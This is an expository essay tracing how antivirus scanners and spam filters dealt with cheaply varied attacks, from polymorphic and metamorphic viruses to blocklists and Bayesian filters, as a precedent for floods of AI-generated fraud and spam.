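# Spam and polymorphic viruses as precedents for floods of AI-generated attacks

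## How free variants change an attack, and the costs that remain

Spam is unsolicited email sent in bulk, usually to sell something or to defraud the reader. A computer virus is a program that spreads by attaching copies of itself to other programs. Both began as floods of identical copies, and for a while defenders could stop them by recognising the copy. Spammers and virus writers then found ways to make every copy look different with almost no effort, so defenders needed other ways to detect them. Since 2022, language models (programs that write fluent text and computer code on request) have made the same kind of variation available to many other attackers, including fraudsters who write to each victim individually and people who submit invented bug reports to software projects. The contests over spam and viruses ran for decades, and researchers measured parts of both, so they are an obvious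 place to look for evidence about how such floods develop.

Neither contest has ended. The security company Kaspersky (2026) classed 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025 as spam, and according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks nearly ten million spam messages a minute. Very little of this reaches a reader. In *The mail you want, not the spam you don't*, written for the Gmail team, Somanchi (2015) put spam at less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox. Spam is the standard case of a volume attack, which succeeds by making very many cheap attempts or by using up the defender's capacity to examine them.

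### Signatures and variants

Cohen (1987) described a virus as a program that can attach itself to other programs and turn them into viruses too. Some viruses also carry a payload, a part of the program that damages the machine or displays a message. The first viruses to infect program files copied themselves exactly, which made them easy to catch. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how a researcher would pick out a sequence of machine instructions that occurred in every copy of a new virus and in no other program. That sequence was the virus's signature, a fixed pattern that a scanner uses to recognise a known attack. The antivirus program then searched every program file on the customer's computer for it. A mail filter can search messages for a known sentence or web link in the same way.

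Signature scanning takes little work because one analysis serves for every copy in the world, but it works only as long as the copies share something that innocent files lack. A variant is a copy of an attack altered to look different but do the same thing. If the attacker changes the passage that the researcher chose as the signature, the scanner misses the variant and the researcher has to begin again. If the attacker changes everything except a short fragment, the researcher can search for the fragment, but short patterns also turn up by chance in harmless programs. Nachenberg describes this problem with early encrypted viruses, whose only constant part might be no more than 10 or 15 distinct bytes. Polymorphic viruses removed even that constant part by generating a new decryption routine for each infection.

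Spammers also automated variation. The operators of Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control), sent each machine a template, some word lists and a list of addresses, and the machine composed a unique message for every address. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), which studied Storm from the inside, attributes such systems to pressure from content filters. Variation is now routine in malicious attachments too. Google reports in a security whitepaper that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from day to day.

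An attacker cannot vary everything, however. Nachenberg notes that a program that mutated at random would usually crash its host and give itself away, so virus writers built engines that change the code's form but preserve its function. A spam message, however it is worded, has to come from some computer and lead to somewhere the spammer can collect money. In *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, Ramachandran and Feamster analysed over 10 million spam messages sent over 18 months to an internet domain with no real users. They argued that rewriting a message costs a spammer almost nothing, while moving to a different internet provider, address range or botnet costs considerably more. They acknowledge that their sample came from a single vantage point, but the argument about relative cost does not depend on the exact figures.

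### The attacker's accounts

A single line of bookkeeping is enough to compare these costs:

profit = V × (d × r × m − c)

Here V is the number of messages sent, d the fraction that pass the defences, r the success rate among those that pass, m the margin per success and c the cost per message. The product d × r is the conversion rate, the fraction of all messages sent that end in a sale, an infection or another success. Kanich and colleagues likewise state that a mailing is profitable as long as the conversion rate times the profit per sale exceeds the cost of delivery.

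The same arithmetic applies to paper advertising, where c is large. Kanich and colleagues cite industry figures showing that printing and posting a million letters costs at least $250,000 and brings about 21,500 replies, or roughly $12 a reply. An advertiser with a margin below $12 loses money even though about one recipient in fifty responds. For email spam they cite a retail price of under $80 per million messages, about a three-thousandth of the postal cost. At that price, a seller with a margin of $50 breaks even on fewer than two sales per million messages. Other researchers had earlier made a similar guess, that one response in a million might be enough. Measurements of what spammers actually earned found modest sums.

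The table shows the result of an invented campaign of 10 million messages, and how it changes when c, d or both fall by a factor of 100. The filters let through 10% of the messages, one in 10,000 of those that pass produces a sale, each sale yields $50, and sending costs $100 per million messages.

| Case | Messages that pass | Sales | Income | Sending cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 100 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
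| c falls 100-fold | 1,000,000 | 100 | $5,000 | $10 | $4,990 |
| d falls 100-fold | 10,000 | 1 | $50 | $1,000 | −$950 |
| Both fall 100-fold | 10,000 | 1 | $50 | $10 | $40 |

Cheaper sending adds $990 to profit, an increase of about a quarter. It could add at most $1,000, the whole cost of sending. A better filter wipes out 99% of the income. So once c is small, a free variant helps the attacker mainly by keeping d high, since it gets the message past a filter that would have stopped an identical copy. The labour it saves is worth little. A variant written for one particular reader might also raise r, which matters for the language-model cases.

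Low cost also lets the spammer make up for filtering by sending more. In the last line of the table, the campaign still makes $40, so each message earns slightly more than it costs, and the spammer can recover the original profit of $4,000 by sending 100 times as many. At the original sending cost, this would not work because every extra message would lose money. This supports the statement by Kanich and colleagues that filters forced spammers to send even more spam. In *The Effect of Filters on Spam Mail*, Reshef and Solan (2005) used a formal model to show that raising the cost of a message always reduces the total that spammers send, whereas better filters protect the people who use them but may increase the total, so that people with old filters receive more.

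The formula ignores the fixed costs of writing the software and renting servers, and its terms are not independent. A spammer who multiplies V will use up the list of addresses, and may attract attention that lowers d.

### What the defender can afford

A defender could bring d to zero by refusing all mail, so the practical limit on lowering d is the damage the filter does to legitimate traffic. That damage is measured in false positives, which are harmless messages, files or users wrongly treated as attacks. Testing organisations track false positives because a product could otherwise score well by flagging too much. *False Alarm Test* (2026), from the antivirus testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, calls a high detection score "effortless" for a vendor who accepts loose rules and the false alarms that come with them.

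Suppose a mail provider handles a million legitimate messages a day and its filter has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The filter sends 1,000 wanted messages to spam folders every day. If spam makes up 45% of traffic, as Kaspersky reports, the provider also receives about 818,000 spam messages a day, and a filter that catches 99.9% of them lets about 800 through. The two kinds of error are about equally common, but losing a wanted message does more harm. Anyone can delete an advertisement in a second, while a missing invoice or job offer sits in a spam folder where only about one message in 800 is legitimate, and few people will search for it.

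Real filters have false positive rates both above and below the invented one. According to Somanchi, Gmail sent under 0.05% of wanted mail to the spam folder. In Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), a regular comparison of commercial filters, one product had a false positive rate of 0.38% and Bitdefender's had no false positives. Bitdefender's filter again had none in the *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026), and caught 99.982% of the spam. Having no false positives means the filter marked no legitimate message in the test set as spam, but it could still do so with other mail. According to *VBSpam for end-users*, Virus Bulletin also weights its scores, mainly so that false positives count for more.

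Variants make it harder to stay within this limit, because the obvious response to a message or program that keeps changing is a looser rule, which covers more of its possible forms but also more innocent messages and programs. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, and calculated how low the false alarm rate must be when attacks are rare. Axelsson imagined a small site that generates a million log entries a day. An intrusion leaves about ten entries, so the day amounts to about 100,000 events, of which two are real intrusions. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, the same 0.1% as the mail filter, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day. Even if the software catches both intrusions, only 2% of the alarms are genuine. To make two alarms in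 three genuine, the false alarm rate has to fall to about one in 100,000, even with perfect detection. At that rate, with a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share of genuine alarms drops to 58%.

The single security officer at such a site would soon learn to ignore the alarm. Axelsson notes that burglars have long known to defeat electronic alarms in the daytime, when the guards are used to false ones. A false-alarm rate that a mail provider might tolerate is useless where attacks are a tiny fraction of events, so any comparison between filters has to account for the mix of good and bad traffic.

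The defender's other limit is the cost of having people review what software cannot settle. Suppose an attacker submits a million items to an institution at the earlier price of $100 per million, and software handles 99% of them correctly. People must review the remaining 10,000, at ten minutes each. That takes 1,667 hours, or about $50,000 at $30 an hour. If the attacker's cost falls 100-fold to $1, the review still costs $50,000. Such a flood can do harm even if no item succeeds, because genuine submissions wait in the same queue. The profit formula understates the danger because it counts only what the attacker gains. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants earned worldwide revenues of about $200 million.

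Machine time is also limited. Antivirus programs can run a suspect file inside a simulated computer and monitor what it does. Nachenberg estimated that five minutes of this per program would expose almost all polymorphic viruses, but thought no ordinary user would tolerate the delay. Most files are clean, so nearly all of the waiting would be unnecessary.

### The levers

Each of the main defences acts on a particular term of the formula. Content filtering, including signatures, lowers d by judging how a message or file looks. Behavioural detection lowers d by judging what a program or account does, as running a program in the simulated computer allows. Reputation lowers d by scoring a sender, file or account on its recorded history, whatever the content looks like. A blocklist, which is a shared list of addresses, domains or files to refuse, is a crude version of this. Charging senders money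 or making them use computing time raises c. Cutting off income, for example by persuading banks to stop handling a merchant's card payments, lowers m, or lowers r if buyers can no longer complete a purchase.

Charging senders and cutting off spammers' income are forms of economic friction, meaning any measure that raises an attacker's cost per attempt or lowers the income per success. In the invented campaign, a charge of a twentieth of a cent per message would remove the entire profit. Legitimate senders would have to pay it too, unless someone could reliably tell them apart from spammers, which was the original problem.

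A new variant defeats a content filter, but by itself it doesn't change the sender's history, the price of sending a message or the attacker's bank account. Attackers can also get around those obstacles by acquiring fresh addresses, stealing computing time and opening new accounts, at costs that vary considerably. For both spam and polymorphic viruses, the question is which of these obstacles remained effective once variants became nearly free.

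## Polymorphic viruses and the scanners that caught them, 1987–2002

Virus writers had automated variation by 1990. But antivirus companies continued to rely on signatures, and they kept up for most of the following decade by changing where in a program they looked and when.

### Searching less of each file

Searching every program file from beginning to end was slow on early personal computers. Nachenberg recalls 4.77-megahertz processors searching hundreds of kilobytes of programs for hundreds of signatures. The list was also growing. Dr. Solomon Software's *1991 Product Launches and Polymorphism*, part of an antivirus company's history of the field, reports 200 to 300 viruses in December 1990 and 1,000 a year later.

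Researchers made scanners faster by exploiting regularities in viruses. Nearly all viruses attached themselves to the beginning or end of the host program, and nearly all were shorter than 4 kilobytes, so a scanner could find the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each file. Entry-point scanning narrowed the search further. A program's entry point is the first instruction that runs when the program starts. A virus has to run before it can spread, so most viruses either sat at the entry point or put a jump there that led to them. The scanner began at the entry point, followed any jumps to their end, and looked for signatures only there.

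Head-and-tail scanning worked only while virus writers put their code at the start or end of a file. Dr. Solomon Software's *1992 Michelangelo* describes Commander Bomber, a virus by a Bulgarian writer who used the name Dark Avenger. It could be anywhere in a file, so scanners had to go back to reading the whole file or find a cleverer way to locate the virus. Entry-point scanning was harder to evade, because a virus must gain control to spread.

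### Encrypted viruses

Some viruses hid their signatures by encrypting their code. The first to do so was Cascade, in 1988, according to Beaucamps (2007) in *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses*. An encrypted virus consists of a scrambled body and a short decryption routine that unscrambles it when the program starts. Most use a new key for each infection, so the body looks different in every copy.

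Nachenberg illustrates this with a notepad of written instructions. In one infected copy, the word VIRUS appears as WJSVT, below a line telling the reader to shift every letter back by one. In the next copy, it appears as XKTWU, with a shift of two. A search for VIRUS finds neither copy. But the line about shifting letters has to stay readable because the computer must carry it out first, and only the number in that line differs between the two copies.

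Researchers therefore used the decryption routine as the signature. Cascade's routine had about thirty unchanging bytes, but signatures taken from the shortest routines could match other files by chance. Lammer (1990), in *1260 Revisited*, considered ten bytes the practical minimum for a search pattern and recommended sixteen. Spinellis observed that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files probably contains any given four-byte pattern. About 4.3 billion such patterns exist, so each should occur about four times in that much random data. A given ten-byte pattern would almost never occur in random data, but program code is far from random, and unrelated programs often share short sequences.

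To guard against such coincidences, scanners made a second check, known as x-raying. When a scanner found a suspicious routine, it tried to undo the encryption, assuming the virus used one of a few simple methods. In the notepad example, someone who knows that the body contains VIRUS and finds WJSVT can see that each letter has moved by one, and can unscramble the rest without reading the instruction. The check worked because most encrypted viruses used simple schemes. Skulason's *The Evolution of Polymorphic Viruses* notes that virus writers could defeat it by adding more operations or layers of encryption, and that most products that had used it had abandoned it.

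### Polymorphic viruses and mutation engines

Virus writers then began to vary the decryption routine as well. Kaspersky's *Year 1990* lists the 1260 virus and its relatives, all by Mark Washburn, as the first polymorphic viruses. 1260 scattered do-nothing instructions among the working ones and reordered the working ones where order made no difference. Skulason dissected it in Virus Bulletin (1990) and found that the longest sequence common to all infected files was three bytes, far too short for a signature. Infected files could still be recognized, because each began with a jump to a point exactly 1,260 bytes before its end and had a timestamp whose seconds value was 62.

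The virus used the timestamp to recognise files it had already infected, because repeated infection makes files grow until somebody notices. Lammer expected virus writers to start choosing marks that many innocent files also carry. A virus would lose little by skipping those files, but a scanner that relied on the same mark would raise a false alarm on every one of them. Skulason likewise notes that false positives are a serious problem for an antivirus company but not for a virus writer, whose program has plenty of other files to infect. Lammer called 1260 "the first sizeable nail in the coffin of virus-specific software" and wrongly predicted that more sophisticated viruses would soon make such software impractical.

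In January 1992 Dark Avenger made the technique available to other virus writers by releasing the Mutation Engine, or MtE. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian 'Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy*, it appeared on several computer bulletin boards with instructions and a Bulgarian telephone number for technical support. *Mutation Engine Report* (Yetiser, 1992) describes it as a component of about 2 kilobytes that a programmer could attach to a virus. For each infection, an engine of this kind generates a new decryption routine and a matching encryption routine, which scrambles the virus body. Nachenberg reports that some engines could generate billions of billions of billions of different routines.

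The better antivirus companies first shipped a detector that found 90 to 99% of MtE infections, and later one that found them all. Missing even a few per cent mattered a great deal. In *Hunting For Metamorphic*, a paper presented in 2001, Ször and Ferrie of the security company Symantec recall tests by the Bulgarian researcher Vesselin Bontchev in which scanners missed up to 10% of infected files. Suppose the owner replaces each detected file from a clean backup, and the virus then infects the clean copy in a new form. If every new form has a 10% chance of escaping detection, and the missed files stay infected, more than half of the files carry an undetected infection after seven rounds, 90% after 22, and eventually all of them.

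Antivirus companies expected many viruses to use the engine, since it saved virus writers work, but only a dozen or two did. According to the Dr. Solomon history, virus writers soon realised that a scanner able to detect one MtE virus could easily detect the others. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) describes how Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus firm Certus, did this by searching for traces of the engine instead of any particular virus. Skulason describes another method, which was to presume every file infected and trace its first instructions until one appeared that the engine could never have produced.

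But new engines followed, and each needed its own detector. Nachenberg (1996) counted 50 engines in the Symantec white paper *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*. Polymorphic viruses made up about 5% of the more than 8,000 known viruses, and only 20 of them were infecting users' computers, though two ranked among the 20 most common viruses of any kind. Specialists wrote the detectors by hand, which could take days or months, and the detectors slowed the scanner and produced false positives.

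Some vendors' products did well in tests without detecting viruses reliably. Skulason describes a company that had access to the virus samples a comparative review was going to use. It apparently added signatures for those samples and scored 100%. Later examination showed that its product detected only 5% of the virus's infections.

### Generic decryption

Beaucamps credits the Russian researcher Eugene Kaspersky with working out a more general method in 1992, and by January 1997, according to Nachenberg, several companies had built it into their scanners. The method, generic decryption, leaves the unscrambling to the virus:

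1. The scanner loads the suspect file into an emulator (a simulated computer), where nothing the file does can affect the real machine.
2. The emulator executes the file's instructions from the entry point. If the file carries a polymorphic virus, these usually lead straight into the decryption routine.
3. The decryption routine unscrambles the virus body into the simulated memory, just as it would on a real computer.
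4. At regular intervals the scanner searches the parts of simulated memory that have changed for signatures of known virus bodies.
5. If a signature matches, the scanner reports the virus by name. If none does, a control module decides whether to continue or to give up and treat the file as clean.

The signature in step 4 is the same kind that researchers used against the first viruses, but generic decryption searches for it only after the virus has decrypted itself. A mutation engine can vary the decryption routine without limit, yet the routine must always produce the same working body for the virus to run. Searching the body also reduces false positives, since the signature can come from anywhere in it and need not be a fragment of a tiny routine.

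Nachenberg writes that this method let researchers add a new polymorphic virus to a scanner within minutes or hours instead of days or months, while writing an elaborate engine often took weeks or months. These are estimates, given without measurements, by an engineer whose employer sold such a scanner. Skulason gives no times but agrees that the method needs far more work at the start and much less for each new virus. Virus writers got a new variant with every infected file at no extra effort, but a researcher could now take just an afternoon to defeat an engine that had often taken weeks or months to write.

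### How long to emulate

The control module in step 5 is the hardest part to get right, because a clean file never produces a match that would end the scan. At Nachenberg's five minutes per program, a disk with 10,000 programs would take almost five weeks to scan. Stopping after the first 15 instructions would make the scanner fast, but it would miss some polymorphic viruses that contain enough pointless instructions to still be running them at that point.

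Antivirus companies responded by spending more time on suspicious files. They wrote heuristics, which are rules of thumb for telling viruses from ordinary programs. An ordinary program usually uses the results of its arithmetic, for example, whereas a polymorphic virus may do arithmetic only for appearance and discard the results. Nachenberg warns that such rules interfere with one another, so changing a set that detects 500 viruses to catch 5 new ones might make it miss 10 of the old ones. Symantec's own product, Striker, used a separate profile for each known virus, drawing on nearly 500 characteristics. It kept running a file only while the file's behaviour matched at least one profile, so it stopped running most clean programs early.

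Emulators still missed some viruses. If a virus decrypted itself only on some occasions, or only after the user pressed a particular key, the emulator might never expose its body. Others depended on the peculiarities of one type of processor, and emulating every file on all 20 or so types would have made the scanner unusably slow. Ször and Ferrie mention viruses that spread only on certain days or only with an active internet connection. For these cases companies went back to hand-written detectors, which Nachenberg thought practical only while such viruses were few. Even where emulation worked, Stepan's *Defeating polymorphism*, written at Microsoft, still found it significantly slower than running code on a real processor, and proposed translating suspect code into a form that the real processor could run safely.

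### Metamorphic viruses

Generic decryption relies on the decrypted body being the same in every copy of a virus, so some virus writers set out to vary the body too. A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole program in each copy, for instance by swapping instructions for equivalent ones, rearranging blocks of code and inserting junk. Ször and Ferrie explain that at some moment while a polymorphic virus runs, a scanner can take a snapshot of its complete decrypted body in memory, but that there is no such moment with a complex metamorphic virus.

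The number of possible variants is a poor guide to how hard a virus is to detect. Win32/Ghost, discovered in 2000, could arrange its ten subroutines in any order, which gives 3,628,800 versions. Ordinary signatures could still catch it because the code within each subroutine didn't change. Win32/Evol, from the same year, was harder to detect because it altered even the numerical constants in its code. Zmist, by a Russian writer called Zombie, took the host program apart, inserted itself among the host's instructions and rebuilt the file.

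Scanners could detect even viruses like these by running them in an emulator and watching for particular actions. In one class of ACG, an older metamorphic virus, the code varied but always called the operating system with the same two values. Evol reassembled its hidden constants just before passing them on, so a scanner could pause the emulator at that point and read them. By then, defenders had stopped relying on what a virus's code looked like, because a virus still had to make the right operating system calls to infect a file, however much its instructions changed.

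This kind of detection was slow. Ször and Ferrie estimated that detecting a single virus, even one found only in researchers' collections, could slow a scanner by 5 to 15%, and most products still missed ACG from time to time. Faster tests produced false positives. In its encrypted form, for example, Zmist enlarged one section of the host program by at least 32 kilobytes in memory but not on disk, but ordinary software that compresses programs did the same.

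Ször and Ferrie called metamorphic viruses one of the great challenges of the decade and expected them to cause major problems on company networks. Six years later, Beaucamps found that few viruses used the advanced techniques, and that those that did were often faulty and easy to stop. This is partly because such viruses were hard to write. Ször and Ferrie say that even a polymorphic virus took its writer weeks or months and often never spread because of its bugs, and a program that must correctly rewrite all of itself offers more chances for error. Zmist needed 32 megabytes of working memory, and because it inserted itself at random places in the host, it sometimes never ran. The change from DOS, the older operating system for personal computers, to Windows also set virus writers back by years, since they had to learn new ways of infecting files. Meanwhile, anyone could cut and paste published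 code to build a worm that mailed itself to thousands of people.

Metamorphism also gave a fast-spreading virus protection it hardly needed. Beaucamps notes that a delay of a few hours or a day was enough for a well-made virus to spread very widely, and regards this as a reason for virus writers to make analysis harder. But a simple new virus could get the same few hours without metamorphism, before anyone had a signature for it. Criminals later found an easier way to produce variants, using generators that they ran on their own servers.

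### What the impossibility results rule out

Nachenberg compared the control module's task to the halting problem. Alan Turing had proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether that program will ever stop. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved a similar result for viruses. Suppose a procedure D could always tell whether a program is a virus. Someone could then write a program that applies D to itself and infects other programs only if D answers that it is not a virus. If D calls the program a virus, it does nothing, and if D calls it harmless, it infects other programs. D is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

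Cohen extended the argument to detection by behaviour, using the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into executable programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by Cohen's definition, because it writes a version of itself into another program. Whether it does so depends on the source code it is given, so judging its behaviour in advance again means judging that code by its appearance.

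In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans points out that these proofs show only that a detector which always answers must be wrong about some program, not that it will be wrong often or about any program a virus writer is likely to produce. Cohen also noted that for any given virus, some scheme can detect it, though no scheme can detect them all, and he suggested tolerating some false alarms and missed viruses. Evans adds that a monitor can watch a program as it runs and block harmful actions without having to predict what the program will do. In theory such a monitor could be perfect, but it is difficult to define harmful actions without forbidding useful ones.

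Ordinary scanners don't try to solve Cohen's problem, because they look for viruses that researchers have already analysed. Spinellis proved that even recognising every mutation of a known virus of limited length is NP-complete. This puts it in a large family of problems for which no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

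The proof relies on satisfiability, another problem in the family, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Spinellis imagined a virus that carries a formula, a counter and a flag that starts as false. In each generation the virus reads the counter as an assignment, tests the formula, sets the flag to true if the formula holds, and adds one to the counter. The formula "(A or B) and not A" has four possible assignments, and only A false and B true satisfies it, so the flag becomes true by the fourth generation. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the flag stays false. A scanner that could always tell quickly whether a program with a true flag and a full counter descends from the original virus would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

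Spinellis also showed that a practical scanner can easily avoid this difficulty by flagging every program that has the virus's structure, whatever the state of the counter and flag. The check then takes time proportional to the length of the file. It will wrongly flag a few programs that could not be descendants of the virus, but hardly anyone would write such a program for an innocent purpose. Spinellis left open whether metamorphic viruses might one day vary so much that a rule loose enough to cover them would also catch many legitimate files. Neither proof establishes how much variation would push false positives past a tolerable rate for real viruses and real software.

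### Why scanners kept their place

Polymorphism gave viruses no advantage against two other defences, which relied entirely on what a virus does. Integrity checking records a checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, for every program on the machine and warns the user if one changes. Behaviour blocking watches running programs and stops suspicious actions, such as writing to other program files. Even the 1260 virus could not infect a file without changing it, and Lammer expected checksums to keep detecting viruses after scanners had failed. Yet Ször and Ferrie remark that neither approach ever became more popular than scanners.

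Integrity checking needs a record of the clean file to compare against. As Spinellis notes, no such record exists when a user receives software of unknown origin, which was when people wanted to know whether a file was safe. Integrity checking can also detect that a file has changed but not why, and legitimate updates change files too. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1992 that such programs set off many false alarms. Virus writers also found ways to evade them. Some viruses, once active in memory, intercepted attempts to read an infected file and supplied its original contents, so the checksum still matched. The Starship virus infected programs only while someone was copying them to a floppy disk. The originals never changed, and the checker on the next computer recorded the infected copy as normal.

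Behaviour blockers had trouble telling a virus from an ordinary installer, since both write program files to the disk. Spinellis thought such preventive measures needed careful administration, and most people looked after their own computers without the training for it. Some viruses also bypassed the blockers by calling the operating system's routines directly. Ször and Ferrie thought such failures did not prove the techniques useless, but said they still needed much more work on Windows.

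A scanner could examine a new disk before anything on it ran and identify the virus it found. Often it could also repair the file, because the decrypted virus body contains the few bytes of the original program that the virus displaced. But somebody had to analyse each new virus before a scanner could identify it. Generic decryption had made that analysis quick enough for companies to sell regular updates, and customers accepted the arrangement.

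## Spam against blocklists and word filters, 1994–2007

Large-scale spam began on Usenet, a network of discussion boards called newsgroups that dated from 1980. Each participating site ran its own server, and the servers copied every message to one another, so a message that one site accepted soon reached all the others. Nobody on Usenet had paying customers or their own program on each user's machine, as antivirus companies did.

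### Usenet

The Internet Society (2017) dates the first large-scale spam to January 1994, when a message headed "Global Alert for All: Jesus is Coming Soon" appeared in every newsgroup. That April two American lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their help with the US green card lottery. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, they hired a programmer to write a script that posted the advertisement separately to 5,500 newsgroups. Newsreading programs could show a single article sent to several groups just once, but because each copy was a separate post, readers saw the advertisement again in every group they followed.

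Users complained to the spammers' internet providers. Wired (1996) followed a spammer named Slaton, whose first mass posting brought one provider more than 1,300 complaints in a weekend. The provider closed his account a few days later, and he joined a competitor. The first provider phoned the competitor to warn it, and the competitor closed his new account by the next day, but Slaton kept signing up elsewhere.

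Volunteers also deleted spam directly. The author of a Usenet article could withdraw it by sending a cancel message, and volunteers wrote programs called cancelbots that sent these messages for other people's spam. Chris Lewis, a Canadian security consultant, told Wired in 1998 that he had cancelled 250,000 messages a month at the peak. But every cancel message had to travel to all the servers, as the spam did, and Lewis estimated that the two together made up as much as 80% of the text crossing Usenet. Hambridge and Lunde (1998), in *DON'T SPEW*, noted that administrators were losing patience with cancelbots, which by then generated as much traffic as the spam.

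In April 1998 Lewis's group stopped cancelling spam, hoping to force providers to control their own customers. Lewis complained in InternetNews' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs* that too many providers relied on the volunteers "to clean up their messes", with "no significant progress" after years of work. The boycott failed. Soon Sunil Paul, who ran a company that sold spam filtering, warned in InternetNews' *Spam Solution Modeled on Success of Anti-Virus Software* that email could become unusable, "the way many people consider newsgroups unusable".

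Usenet still exists, but Google stopped carrying new posts from it on 22 February 2024. Google said that legitimate discussion had declined because users had moved to social media and web forums, and that much of what remained was file sharing and spam. Spam probably drove some of those users away, but they also had better places to go, and nobody seems to have measured the two effects separately.

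Usenet's design made defending against spam laborious, because volunteers had to remove each spam message from every server. Sites that did nothing also benefited from their work. An email provider, by contrast, can refuse a message on its own, and its own customers benefit.

### Open relays and blocklists

Cranor and LaMacchia (1998) reported in *Spam!* that spam made up about 30% of incoming mail at America Online, then a leading internet service, on most days in the spring and early summer of 1997. Studying mail logs that July, they found that spam made up about 10% of mail on parts of the AT&T and Lucent company networks and under 2% at a large internet provider. A bulk mailer could buy a million addresses for under $100, and could also buy software that sent 250,000 messages an hour with forged headers. Headers, the lines at the top of a message, record who sent it and how it travelled,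 so forging them defeated filters that relied on the sender's name.

The IP address, which identifies the connecting machine, is much harder to forge because the receiving server has to send replies to it. Spammers hid their own IP addresses by using open relays, mail servers that forward messages from anyone to anyone. One provider estimated that relayed spam had made up 15% of its mail traffic before it installed protection in March 1997.

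That year two internet engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began keeping a list of IP addresses that had sent them spam. According to RFC Editor's *RFC 5782*, the technical description of such lists, they first distributed this Realtime Blackhole List to network routers, which could then refuse all traffic from a listed address. Many network managers wanted to block only email, so Rand and Vixie also published the list through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn names such as example.com into IP addresses. ZyTrax's *DNSBL (DNS Black List)* gives an example of how a mail server consults a list of this kind:

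1. A machine connects to deliver a message, and the receiving server notes its IP address, say 192.168.2.135.
2. The server reverses the order of the four numbers, giving 135.2.168.192.
3. It adds the name of the blocklist, giving 135.2.168.192.blacklist.example.com.
4. It looks up that name in the DNS, as it would look up any other. If the blocklist contains the address, the lookup returns a result, conventionally 127.0.0.2. Otherwise the answer is that no such name exists.

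A mail server that uses a blocklist can refuse a connection before it receives any of the message, so rewording the message does not help the spammer. Blocklists suited a period when a few companies sent much of the spam. When Cyber Promotions, perhaps the largest of them, lost its internet connection in late September 1997, the share of spam in the AT&T and Lucent mail dropped significantly. It began rising again after the first week of October.

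Spammers evaded blocklists by changing the machines they sent from. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not To Work*, a 2004 talk on requiring senders to do computing work, Clayton and Laurie described spammers moving from disposable dial-up accounts to open relays, then to open proxies (programs that pass on anyone's connections) on home broadband, and then to machines infected with malicious software. One blocklist, SORBS, by then contained 1.4 million open proxies of one type and 1.15 million of another, whereas earlier blocklists had targeted a few dozen rogue sites. Datamation reported that specialists, some of whom sold filtering, blamed proxies created by the Sobig and MyDoom viruses for much of the growth in spam. Spam had been 24% of email a year earlier, and they expected it to reach 80% within months.

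Blocklists gave spammers a reason to switch machines often, and infected home computers were ideal for that. But these computers also supplied free bandwidth, and home broadband was spreading, so spammers would probably have used them even without blocklists.

Blocklists also caused false positives. Clayton and Laurie pointed out that the operators followed no common rules and answered to practically nobody, and that people had used lists for personal vendettas. Operators commonly listed 256 neighbouring addresses at once, which blocked mail from innocent customers of the spammer's hosting company.

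### Filters that learn from words

A blocklist could not stop the first messages from a newly infected machine, so defenders also examined the text. Early filters searched for words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe", which also occur in legitimate mail (MCPmag, *Understanding Bayesian Analysis*, 2003). In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) found that searching for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of a personal collection of spam, with 1.2% false positives. After six months of writing such rules, Graham could catch the last few per cent of spam only by accepting more false positives. In a study at AT&T and Lucent, administrators spent 4 to 20 hours a week updating their rules. The rules blocked an estimated 60 to 80% of spam in the later months of the study, but then became less effective as spammers changed tactics.

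Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, calculated the rules from examples instead. Their method, naive Bayes, starts with mail that a user has already sorted and counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. For a new message it computes

P(spam | words) / P(legitimate | words) = P(spam) / P(legitimate) × P(word 1 | spam) / P(word 1 | legitimate) × P(word 2 | spam) / P(word 2 | legitimate) × …

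The left side is the odds that a message containing these words is spam. The first ratio on the right compares the amounts of spam and legitimate mail the user receives. Each later ratio compares the fraction of spam containing a word with the fraction of legitimate mail containing it.

Suppose a user receives equal amounts of both, so the first ratio is 1, and a new message contains three words with these invented frequencies:

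| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 30% | 3% | 10 |
| unsubscribe | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| pills | 5% | 0.1% | 50 |

The odds that the message is junk are 10 × 20 × 50, or 10,000 to 1, which is a probability of 99.99%. Sahami and colleagues classified a message as junk only if that probability was above 99.9%, so that legitimate mail would rarely be mistaken for junk. The filter would therefore block this message.

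The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent. A spam containing "free" is probably more likely than other spam to contain "unsubscribe", so multiplying the ratios counts some evidence twice and exaggerates the certainty. Sahami and colleagues did not treat the probabilities as exact, but found that the 99.9% threshold worked.

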